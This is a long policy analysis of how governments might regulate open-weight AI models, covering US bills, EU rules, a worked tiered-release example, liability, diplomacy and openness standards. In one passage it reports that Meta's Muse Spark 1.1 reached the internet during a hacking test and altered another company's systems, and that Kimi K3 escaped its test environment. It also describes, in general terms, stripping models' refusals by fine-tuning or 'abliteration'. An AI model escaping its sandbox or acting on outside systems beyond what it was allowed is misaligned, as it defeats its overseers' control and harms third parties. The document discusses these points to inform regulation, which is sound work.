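*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by early December. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no exemption for open weights, so a general rule about releasing a model would presumably also apply to uploading its weights.

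Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. A mistaken refusal would hurt the developer, since a model can fall behind within months. Opponents might also argue in court that a ban on publishing weights violates the right to free speech.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Developers released several generations of open models in the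 18 months before December 2026, so many more could be public before the standards applied.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers open weights without naming them as a category. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which clearly includes uploading weights. It also lists the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification", so a developer that had offered a model through an API might have to assess it again before publishing the weights. That rule would fit Moonshot's practice of opening its API first.

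The July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Only "very large" developers would need assessment by a licensed independent organisation. A company counts as very large if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Amazon could meet that definition, but Z.ai would fall far short of both figures. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally backed the new one.

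| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Which models | If a model fails | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | Government, if the developer agrees | Those above a hacking threshold set by the NSA director | No stated penalty, though officials have asked for limited launches | Reportedly exempt |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The developer | Presumed above 10^25 calculations, or designated by the Commission | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can fine it or restrict the model | Same duties as closed models |
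| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Above 10^26 calculations, with outside assessment only for very large developers (July text) | Government can block it | Publishing weights can require a new assessment (July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models | No approval, so no release | No known exemption |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Frontier models | Commerce Secretary can block it | No known exemption |

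None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier House draft would have entirely exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas California and New York use revenue only to decide who counts as a large developer. A small company with an open model trained with a very large amount of compute could therefore have duties in California even if Congress exempted it.

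### The arguments for equal, lighter and stricter rules

MacCarthy argues for equal rules because open and closed models can misbehave in the same ways. During a hacking test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and it makes little sense to excuse that version from the tests given to 1.1 just because more people will be able to use it.

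Critics answer that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, for example through fine-tuning. That is true, but a closed developer can notice the attempt and respond. A better reply is that testers should remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do. Identical rules would also be a problem for open developers, who could not comply with a law that required them to monitor users and suspend abusers. Equal treatment can sensibly mean that the same abilities trigger a test and that an open release should pose no more danger to the public than a closed one, but it can't mean that every requirement is the same.

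The case for lighter rules is that open developers are often small and keep prices down. A fixed compliance cost that is trivial for Google could stop a university from publishing a model. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, praised the FRONTIER Act for covering only a handful of companies and leaving start-ups alone.

The cost of compliance is a reason to help small developers, but many open developers are large, including Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Alibaba. Exempting open models would therefore help some companies that don't need it, while excluding small closed developers. A small company can also publish a dangerous model, perhaps by fine-tuning one that somebody else spent $100 million to train. A government can reduce the burden by paying for the tests or simplifying the forms, and still act on the results.

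Özcan and colleagues want stricter rules for advanced open models because a release cannot be undone. They argue that a model that cannot be released safely should not be released. Their argument seems the strongest of the three, and it supports a wider margin for error when testers are unsure whether a model is safe.

The most serious objection to stricter rules for open models is that refusing a release may not keep the ability out of anyone's hands. If an equally capable open model is already public, a ban mainly deprives lawful users of a choice. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, and that loss of control is just as permanent. Stricter rules are therefore easiest to defend for the first open model with a dangerous ability, and become harder to defend as similar open models are released. Regulators would still need a fixed baseline for that comparison. The July FRONTIER text partly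 provides one, because it excuses a model for giving out information only if people can get it from a source other than a general AI model. But elsewhere it counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's open model had already made such help public.

### Tiered release, applied to one model

Özcan and colleagues propose a set of release options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Most models would stay open. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value could go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier. The researchers give no numerical thresholds and ask government AI institutes to develop them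 with specialists in fields such as biology. Chinese scholars have also proposed tiers, though partly to keep strategic technology in China.

Suppose a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million has trained a model called Heron. The model has a trillion weights but uses only 50 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight per token, so training on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 calculations. That is just below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and less than a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

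Testers remove Heron's refusals and fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. In biology, it helps beginners no more than existing open models do. In hacking, it turns 40% of published security fixes into working attacks, compared with 15% for the best existing open model. Under the tiered approach, the weights stay private for now because of the hacking result, though the biology result alone would have allowed a release.

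The start-up could give the weights to security teams, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If it approves 200 organisations and each has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. With 20 organisations, it is about 18%. Verified download therefore suits a small group with good security. The other researchers should get the sandbox, which works much like hosted access and which the start-up can shut down.

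After four months, software makers have fixed many of the flaws that Heron could find, and a rival's open model has reached 35% on the same test. The testers could then approve a full release. If nothing had changed, the start-up could retrain Heron with less hacking material and submit it again. If the biology test had shown that Heron could help beginners get much closer to making a weapon, even letting 20 laboratories download it would be hard to justify.

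Under the rules now in force, Heron could be released without any of this. An American start-up releasing it would apparently be exempt from the August framework because the model is open. In the EU, the start-up would get the open-source relief unless the Commission noticed the model and designated it as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model trained with a lot of compute but with no special hacking skill could face more duties than Heron's developer.

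### Who should set the threshold?

A developer can easily count a model's training calculations before training ends, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. But the count is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. The July FRONTIER text lets regulators raise its computing threshold but not lower it, which makes the problem worse. If developers learn to build a model like Heron with a tenth of the computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

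A threshold based on tested ability, like the one in Trump's order, matches the danger more closely. Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them. But developers need to know which kind of ability counts toward the threshold, roughly where the limit is, and how to appeal. A university team on its first release may not have the government contacts that large companies can ask.

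Developers could set the limits themselves, as Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework largely allows. They know their models best, but they also lose money when a model fails to meet the limits. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. Having the government set the limits seems right. Officials could still use training compute as an easy measure of which models to examine first, as long as they can also examine a smaller model with worrying abilities.

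### Who should pay for testing?

A first screening can be cheap. AISI's short hacking tests cost roughly $6 per task with GLM-5.2, so running all 70 tasks ten times would cost about $4,200, plus staff time. Expert attempts to bring out a model's worst behaviour cost far more, and trials with human volunteers cost more still. It would make sense to screen many models and keep the expensive tests for those that do unusually well.

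Large developers can pay for their own audits. Under the July FRONTIER text, they would hire an outside auditor, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee. An auditor that fails too many models may still lose customers, so a regulator that assigned auditors to companies would get more independent results. For small developers, public funding is the better option because the public gets most of the benefit from a careful test of a free model.

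Governments haven't clearly budgeted for this testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's order relies on existing funds and that it is unclear what resources its benchmarking will have. Underfunding would be a particular problem under a licensing law like MONITOR, because developers would wait in a queue while foreign rivals released their models.

### Who answers for a modified copy?

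Suppose someone downloads an open model, removes its refusals and posts the new version, and another person uses that version to attack a hospital. The attacker is responsible, but the hospital may never find them, so it will look for someone else to sue.

EU rules transfer some duties to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Heron, that threshold would be 3 × 10^24 calculations. Removing safeguards can cost tens of dollars, so the most worrying modification would fall far below it. The threshold spares thousands of harmless fine-tuners the paperwork, but a rule about dangerous changes would have to be based on what the change does.

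The July FRONTIER text has the opposite problem, because it counts the computing used for a model's original training together with that used for any later fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a very large public model might become a "frontier developer" required to publish reports. Regulators could avoid this by counting only the modifier's own computing, but the rules would then fail to cover someone who strips a model's safeguards.

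Liability for damage is a separate matter. The EU's new product liability directive, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes those who substantially modify a product liable as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer's model would normally be exempt, but the model of a company that publishes weights to win customers for its API might not be. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This suits cases where an agent breaks into a company by accident, but it suits the hospital attack poorly because the attacker intended it. It also raises the question of whose model a heavily altered copy is.

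Making the original developer pay for every later misuse would probably end most open releases, since no insurer could estimate the cost. Complete immunity would give developers less reason to test. The law could instead hold the developer responsible for dangers that a competent test would have revealed before release, including what the model can do once someone removes its refusals. People who add a dangerous ability, or knowingly distribute a version built for attacks, would be liable for doing so. A developer that tested properly and published the results would have a defence. It would still be hard to prove in court which model an attacker used.

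### When a foreign developer publishes anyway

A country's approval requirement works only on developers that need something from that country. If the US government refused to approve an American model and the Chinese developer Moonshot published an equal one three months later, the refusal would give defenders three extra months, and the American company might lose its market.

MacCarthy argues that a ban on models that fail testing could still be enforced against foreign ones through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. He compares it to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison holds for ordinary businesses, which would stop using a banned model, and for casual users, who wouldn't search for an illegal copy. It is weaker for a skilled criminal group, which needs only one copy. The ban would still be easier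 to defend than the bans on Chinese models that some US officials discussed in July, because it would also apply to an American model with the same test result.

Governments can also test a foreign model without the developer's permission once its weights are public, as British and American testers have done with Chinese models. Testing at that stage can't undo the release, but it can show hospitals which flaws to fix first, help ministries decide what to buy, and give hosts a reason to add filters. Testing before the upload would be more useful, but it requires the foreign developer's cooperation. MacCarthy would require developers to pass US safety checks before selling in the American market. That might persuade Moonshot, which wants revenue from American clouds, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away under the MIT licence and doesn't need American customers.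 In that case, only the developer's own government can stop the upload.

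## What can diplomacy do to keep open models available across borders?

When only the developer's own government can stop a model's weights from being uploaded, other countries that want the model, or want it tested first, have to negotiate with that government. In 2026 governments praised open models in several agreed texts, but the terms they announced don't oblige anyone to keep publishing weights or to give notice before stopping. Diplomacy looks more useful for narrow promises that governments can keep by themselves, such as not banning a model because of the country it comes from, or comparing tests of whether models can help with biological weapons.

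### What one government can ask of another

A country that imports models can promise to judge them by their behavior rather than their country of origin. It could still ban a model that failed a test, but it couldn't ban all Chinese models. Most governments would insist on an exception for their own sensitive systems, which would probably cover the US rules that keep DeepSeek off government systems. A government could then extend the exception to hospitals, banks and power companies until the promise applied to very little, so an agreement would have to list the systems it excepts.

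A country that exports models can promise notice before it cuts access. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models took effect within hours, and China's October draft required companies to register exports from the day of the announcement. Ninety days' notice would let a foreign ministry download the current weights and look for another supplier. The delay would do little harm to the exporter's security, because nobody can withdraw copies that are already published. But no government would agree to let a developer publish a model that the government thinks is dangerous just because the notice period hadn't ended. The promise would therefore have to cover changes of policy, such as an end to China's automatic licences, and exclude decisions about a single model that failed a test.

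Governments can also recognise each other's tests. An open model reaches every country at once, so in principle each has a reason to test it before release. If ten governments each took the 30 days that President Trump's June order allows, one after another, the release would be delayed by 300 days, which is longer than most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. One test that all ten accepted would avoid this.

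The remaining requests concern dangerous capabilities. If a government learns that a forthcoming open model can build working exploits, it could warn other governments so that they can fix their software before the model is released. Governments could also agree that nobody may publish a model that can do certain things, such as give serious help with biological weapons.

None of this guarantees a supply of open models, because the companies that make them decide whether to release them. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, four months after China's president had urged developers to be open. A government can promise not to obstruct developers, but it can't easily guarantee a release unless it pays for the model or owns the company.

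### What governments agreed in 2026

The declaration of the India AI Impact Summit in February presented open-source and other accessible approaches as one way to spread AI. Both the United States and China endorsed it, partly because it was voluntary.

APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that also includes both countries, came closer to a policy on open models. Its digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July and issued a statement encouraging members to "support open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance" (APEC, 2026). A day earlier, US officials had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened sanctions. The statement did not contradict the US officials, because the ministers only encouraged support for open models and also asked members to respect intellectual property rights.

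The security condition is hard to apply to open weights. The ministers want assurance "through development and deployment", but a developer that has published its weights has no part in most deployments. The ministers also don't define what counts as assurance, so a government can use the condition to justify either accepting a model or keeping it out.

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed of these texts. The version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Developers of frontier models acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which finds and deletes the part of a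 model's internal activity that produces refusals. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development".

That sentence appears in the developers' part of the text. It acknowledges a problem but commits no one to a solution, and it contains no government promise to leave open models alone. Another clause commits developers to mechanisms that can shut a model down, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

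The Paris Call does more for testing. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository that could include test methods and results. A small country could then look up what British testers found instead of repeating the work. The text is weaker on warnings, since the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks teeth. The bigger weakness for open models is that Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, which make nearly all of the strongest ones, did not sign.

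The United States and China have dealt with each other separately. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both announcements, in which the governments say they will "exchange views on risks and benefits" but do not mention open models. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version says "AI".

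An incident channel could carry a warning about a dangerous release, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The definition matters more for open models than for closed ones, because if an "incident" means an attack that has already happened, the warning comes after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. To be useful, the definition would have to include test results from before the weights are released.

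China also founded a permanent body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July. The table compares the five agreements.

| Agreement | Who took part | Who is missing | What governments have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| India summit declaration, February | Most large AI powers, including the US and China | Few major countries | Nothing binding |
| WAICO agreement, July | 29 countries, led by China | The US and the EU countries | Take part in a joint organisation |
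| APEC's Chengdu Statement, July | 21 Pacific economies, including the US and China | The EU, India and Brazil, which are not in APEC | Nothing binding |
| Trump–Xi announcement, September | The US and China | Everyone else | Hold talks and set up an incident channel |
| Paris Call, November | Nine countries and nine companies | The US and China | Publish some test findings, with no deadline or penalty |

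As often happens in diplomacy, the texts that both the United States and China accepted require very little. Neither country, though their companies lead in open models, has accepted the more demanding text.

### China's offer to developing countries

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the founding members signed the WAICO agreement. Webster translates one line of the speech as "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He disagrees with listeners who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights. His reasons are that the next of Xi's four points called on countries to "ensure security and controllability", and that Chinese law regularly pairs development with security in this way.

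*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports this cautious reading. It notes that nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was in talks with developers about foreign access, with options as far-reaching as a ban on public release. The Chinese government was therefore offering the models to the world while considering whether to stop supplying them.

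Chinese companies are short of computing power, which gives them one reason to let foreign ministries run the weights on the ministries' own machines. Diplomats can present this offer as a gift, although it stems partly from a commercial weakness.

Demand for Chinese chips is another. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 with an unusual number format, which it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese-made chips. When DeepSeek's next major model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day. The argument is that foreign engineers who get used to these models may later buy the chips that run them best.

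Sharma sees the coordination as a sign of deliberate strategy. It may be, but any chipmaker has a commercial reason to support a popular model immediately, as Nvidia does. Sharma also reports that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the models don't yet tie anyone to Chinese hardware.

China also wants more say over technical rules. Its telecoms company Huawei sold network equipment cheaply around the world, and state credit financed many of the sales. Sharma argues that this helped Huawei to lead in patents declared essential to 5G, and gave China the standing to propose a new design for the internet at the UN's telecoms agency. WAICO might give China similar influence over AI rules by providing a forum where it sets the agenda.

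Company interests explain these releases at least as much as diplomacy does. Z.ai and Moonshot published their weights mainly to win attention and customers, and they would probably have done so even if Xi had said nothing. The government can take credit for releases it neither ordered nor paid for, but a country that accepts the offer should not treat it as a state guarantee.

### Is WAICO another Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank?

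The closest precedent for WAICO is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender that China set up in Beijing in 2016. China felt it had too little influence in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, so it created an institution in which it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain, Germany and France joined, and the bank started with 57 founding members.

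WAICO resembles the bank in a few ways. It is based in China and sits outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It also appeals to countries that feel left out of existing clubs. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, which gave WAICO some legitimacy. WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a principle of "extensive consultation", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

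WAICO has attracted a narrower group so far. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports 12 founding members in Asia, 10 in Africa, three in Latin America (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) and three in Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). That makes 28, or 29 if the Asian figure excludes China, so the founding members include neither the United States nor any EU country. The choices of large, independent-minded members such as Brazil and Indonesia will show whether WAICO becomes more than a group of countries friendly to China.

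The bigger difference is what members receive. A country that borrows from the bank signs a contract, gets money on agreed dates and can complain if the money doesn't arrive. The weights of Qwen or Kimi come with a licence for the current version and no promise of another. WAICO could offer something comparable to a loan by guaranteeing members notice before China restricts releases, or continued access to new versions for public services. The aims China has announced are much more general.

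Such a guarantee would have been useful in October, when China proposed its licensing system for AI exports. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that month, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, that the draft could mark a shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke's calmer column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing wasn't cutting off the supply but was "making clear that it can". Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later fits that view. But both pieces point to the same risk for a government deciding what to build on, that the availability of the next model now depends on a ministry as well as a company.

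### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can then help with financing and diplomacy. The order calls for models but doesn't specify whether they should be open or closed, so a group could include open models such as Amazon's Ergo or Nvidia's Nemotron, but the order doesn't encourage it to.

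The programme had achieved little by September 2026, when Sharma judged that Washington's export programmes remained "closer to paper than practice". American companies are already strong abroad without it. For example, African governments' AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Nvidia has taken advantage of the demand for national AI through partnerships in which governments build data centres that use its chips. These deals give a country more control over its models than a subscription to Claude would, but they make it dependent on Nvidia.

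The US government's doubts about open exports predate the programme. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a 2024 report from the Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that rival countries could learn from the design of American open models and that this might undercut chip controls. By then, leading laboratories had already built models on the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. The warning is much less relevant now that China makes the best open models and American companies fine-tune them.

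A package of closed models has a weakness as a diplomatic offer, because the buyer wants protection against being cut off and the June order showed that the US government can cut off a closed model overnight. Washington has also been an unreliable supplier of computing power. It capped many countries' access to advanced chips in January 2025, then dropped the rule in May. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* summarises a commentary whose title makes the general point, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*.

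An open American model would solve part of this problem. A country that received Ergo's weights with its chips could keep running both if relations with the United States worsened. The US government would lose the power to switch the model off, but that power is less valuable than it looks because using it drives customers away. Amazon would still earn money from the cloud services and support in the package. Until recently, no open American model was good enough. Sharma complained in September that American laboratories treated open models as a side project. Amazon's release of Ergo in December makes an open American package at least possible.

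### Do free models buy influence?

Both strategies rest on the claim that countries will become attached to whoever supplies their models. Sharma makes the best case for this using telecoms. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network with equipment from ZTE, a Chinese company. No Western lender had offered such terms, and the number of mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government then depended so heavily on ZTE that, to recover some bargaining power, it had to split the next contract and switch part of its network to Huawei, another Chinese company.

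Switching was also expensive for the United States. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, then had to add another $3 billion, and the work is still not finished six years later.

Replacing a model is far easier because it requires no work on towers or cables. A ministry that has kept its training data and test questions can fine-tune another base model and check whether the results are as good. Singapore's national language project, SEA-LION, has built versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma describes this mixing of base models across South-East Asia as a deliberate hedge, and accepts that dependence on Chinese models is shallow for now.

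Some national AI projects train their own models from scratch. Consensus Drift counts 50 language-model projects in an index of government-backed AI. Of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 17 started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. So 23 of the 40 relied at least partly on an outside supplier for a base model. The other 17 did not, though they may still rely on foreign chips.

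Malaysia's case shows that other kinds of dependence can give a supplier more power than dependence on its open model. In 2025 Malaysia's government announced the launch of what it called a sovereign AI system, which ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. It retracted the announcement within a day, under pressure from the United States. Supplying the free model did not give China enough influence to protect the project. The United States had no model to withdraw from that system, so its leverage must have come from elsewhere, such as trade or Malaysia's need for American chips.

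American experience also counts against the simple claim that giving away weights reliably brings influence. Llama was the most common base for national projects in the index, yet there is little sign that countries using it followed American policy on anything else. Influence is hard to observe, though, because a government may avoid criticising a supplier without saying why.

WAICO's membership is weak evidence for the other side. Brazil joined, and Rio de Janeiro's model is built on Qwen, but Brazil was already China's partner in the BRICS group of emerging economies. A city technology company's choice of model is also unlikely to have decided national foreign policy.

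Free weights alone therefore seem to bring goodwill and customers more than obedience. The risk grows when the supplier also provides cloud services and training. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model, and has promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. A ministry with one translation tool can move it elsewhere in weeks, but a ministry with dozens of tools on Huawei's cloud, run by engineers who have only used Huawei's software, would face a much longer and more expensive move. It would also depend on Huawei for every new version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europe that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another.

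A buyer can limit the danger by retesting its main applications every year on a model from a second country and recording how much switching would cost. If that cost keeps rising, the supplier is gaining leverage, even while the weights stay free.

Importing countries also have bargaining power, because Chinese developers want foreign customers and Chinese diplomats object to bans based on origin. A group of importers, such as the EU, Brazil and Indonesia, could promise not to impose such bans outside a short list of sensitive systems. In return, China would promise several months' notice before it ends automatic licences for open releases. Each side could check the other's compliance, because bans and licensing rules are public. The promise should limit China's freedom of action only slightly if China means what it says about its draft leaving most technology freely exportable.

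### Could rivals agree on biological weapons alone?

A broad agreement between the United States and China on open models is unlikely soon. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip controls, China's main complaint, out of the September talks. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safety rules because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

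Biology may be the exception, because a pandemic would cross borders whoever started it. Neither government gains if a model published in the other country helps a terrorist make a pathogen. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and experts in both already treat the ability to help make a pathogen as a limit on which models should be published. In China, a framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI and a list proposed by the scholar Huang Li would each rule out publishing a model with that ability.

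Hacking is a much worse subject for a joint US-Chinese test than biological weapons. The two governments hack each other, and the NSA, which decides for the US which models count as dangerously capable of hacking, is also a spy agency. It has classified its testing process and is unlikely to share it with Beijing. Neither government admits to wanting biological weapons, so each has less to hide on that subject.

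The US and Chinese governments have at least put testing on the agenda. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would fall far short of an agreed limit, but an agreement on biology could start with it.

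Two countries could agree on topics and pass marks, and each could then test its own developers' models before release, with the refusals removed. Each would keep its questions secret, because a good list of questions about making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one, and because developers could train their models to do badly on questions they had seen. The governments would share their results and describe their methods to each other.

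Using separate questions also catches more mistakes. If each country's test missed 20% of dangerous models (an invented figure) and the tests failed independently, only 4% would get past both. With shared questions, the second test would tend to miss the same models as the first, so it would add much less.

The second test is only useful before the upload, so a rival's scientists would have to be allowed to use an unreleased model. The developer of an open model could accept this more easily than the developer of a closed one, because it is about to publish the weights and has few secrets left to protect. It could give the foreign testers hosted access for the last two weeks and keep the weights until release day. After the upload, anyone could repeat the tests on the published weights, so a country that had reported a false result would risk being caught. Arms control rarely offers such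 an easy check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

Agreeing where to set the limit would be the hardest part. CNAS notes that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgements may be wrong, and an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide. The governments might have to start with a cautious limit and raise it as trials with human volunteers produced evidence. Until then, vaccine researchers would lose access to some useful models unless developers offered them as a monitored service.

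The two countries would also need the power to act when a model fails a test. China's proposed licensing system would let its ministry refuse the licence. The US government has no comparable law for a domestic open release, so it would have to rely on the developer's consent until Congress passes a law like the bills it is now considering.

A narrow agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the danger than the Paris Call does with nine countries, because American and Chinese companies make almost all of today's strongest open models. It would still leave out France, where Mistral publishes its models, and anyone who later learns to train a leading one.

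## What can technical standards do for open models?

Governments must describe and test models in the same way before they can share test results, or judge a model by its behaviour instead of the country it comes from. Technical standards can help them define openness, simplify licences, check that weight files are genuine and measure what a modified model can do. The tools for licensing and checking files already work fairly well. Governments most need a common test for modified models, and no standards body has yet produced a detailed one.

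### Defining openness

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source software licences, sets the strictest common definition of open-source AI. Its *Open Source AI Definition* requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer has to publish the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It may withhold data that it can't legally share, such as patient records, but must describe that data in detail.

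The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, grades models by how open they are. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the foundation's LF AI & Data group, lists 17 components of a model and sorts releases into three classes, of which Class III is the least open.

| | OSI definition | Class III (Open Model) | Class II (Open Tooling) | Class I (Open Science) |
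|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free for any use | Free for any use | Free for any use | Free for any use |
| Code | Everything used to train and run the system | The model's architecture | Also the code for training, running and testing it | Also the code that prepared the data |
| Training data | A detailed description, and where to get what is available | A summary, called a data card | A data card | The datasets themselves |

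Kimi K3 fails the OSI definition and doesn't reach even Class III, because Moonshot's special terms for large hosts restrict how the weights can be used. More documentation alone wouldn't change either result. If Moonshot switched to the MIT licence and published the required documents, such as a data card, K3 could reach Class III. It would still fail the OSI definition unless Moonshot also released the training code and data information.

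Few models meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI. When volunteers tested models against it, OLMo, Pythia and three others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, according to OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. OSI doesn't certify individual models, so a developer can call its model open source without any official body checking.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 agreed that openness "is not binary" and adopted a four-level scale. The analyst firm RedMonk used this scale in a survey of 68 models, described in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Of the 40 models that were not closed, 20 were "open weights" and 20 were "weights available", which means their licences restrict use. None reached the two higher levels, which require more than weights. K3 would count as "weights available", although most people call it an open-weight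 model.

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the OSI definition did not gain support and that judging each component separately is probably better. Judging components separately seems right for a ministry choosing a model, because none of the 40 models earned the OSI label, so the label can't help the ministry compare them. The OSI definition is more useful to researchers who want to rebuild a model. Neither scheme measures how dangerous a model is, so a model that can build exploits could get the same grade as a harmless translation model.

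### Simpler licences

A company that adopts a model has to know what the licence allows. Most corporate lawyers already know the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, but they have to review each custom licence from scratch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review takes 15 hours at $400 an hour. A start-up that tries ten models under ten custom licences spends $60,000 on lawyers, compared with $6,000 if all ten use the same licence. It then has to comply with ten sets of terms.

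Usage limits make this harder because a company can break one without changing how it uses the model. For example, a small host could cross Moonshot's $20 million revenue threshold when a larger company buys it, because affiliates' revenue counts. Meta's Llama licence limits commercial use above certain user numbers and forbids using Llama to train competing models. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that such restrictions may be well intended but are often hard to interpret.

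Nearly 60% of models labelled "open" have no licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. A cautious company can't assume that it may use such a model commercially. Even a familiar licence leaves some doubt, because software licences rely mainly on copyright, and courts may decide that copyright doesn't cover weights.

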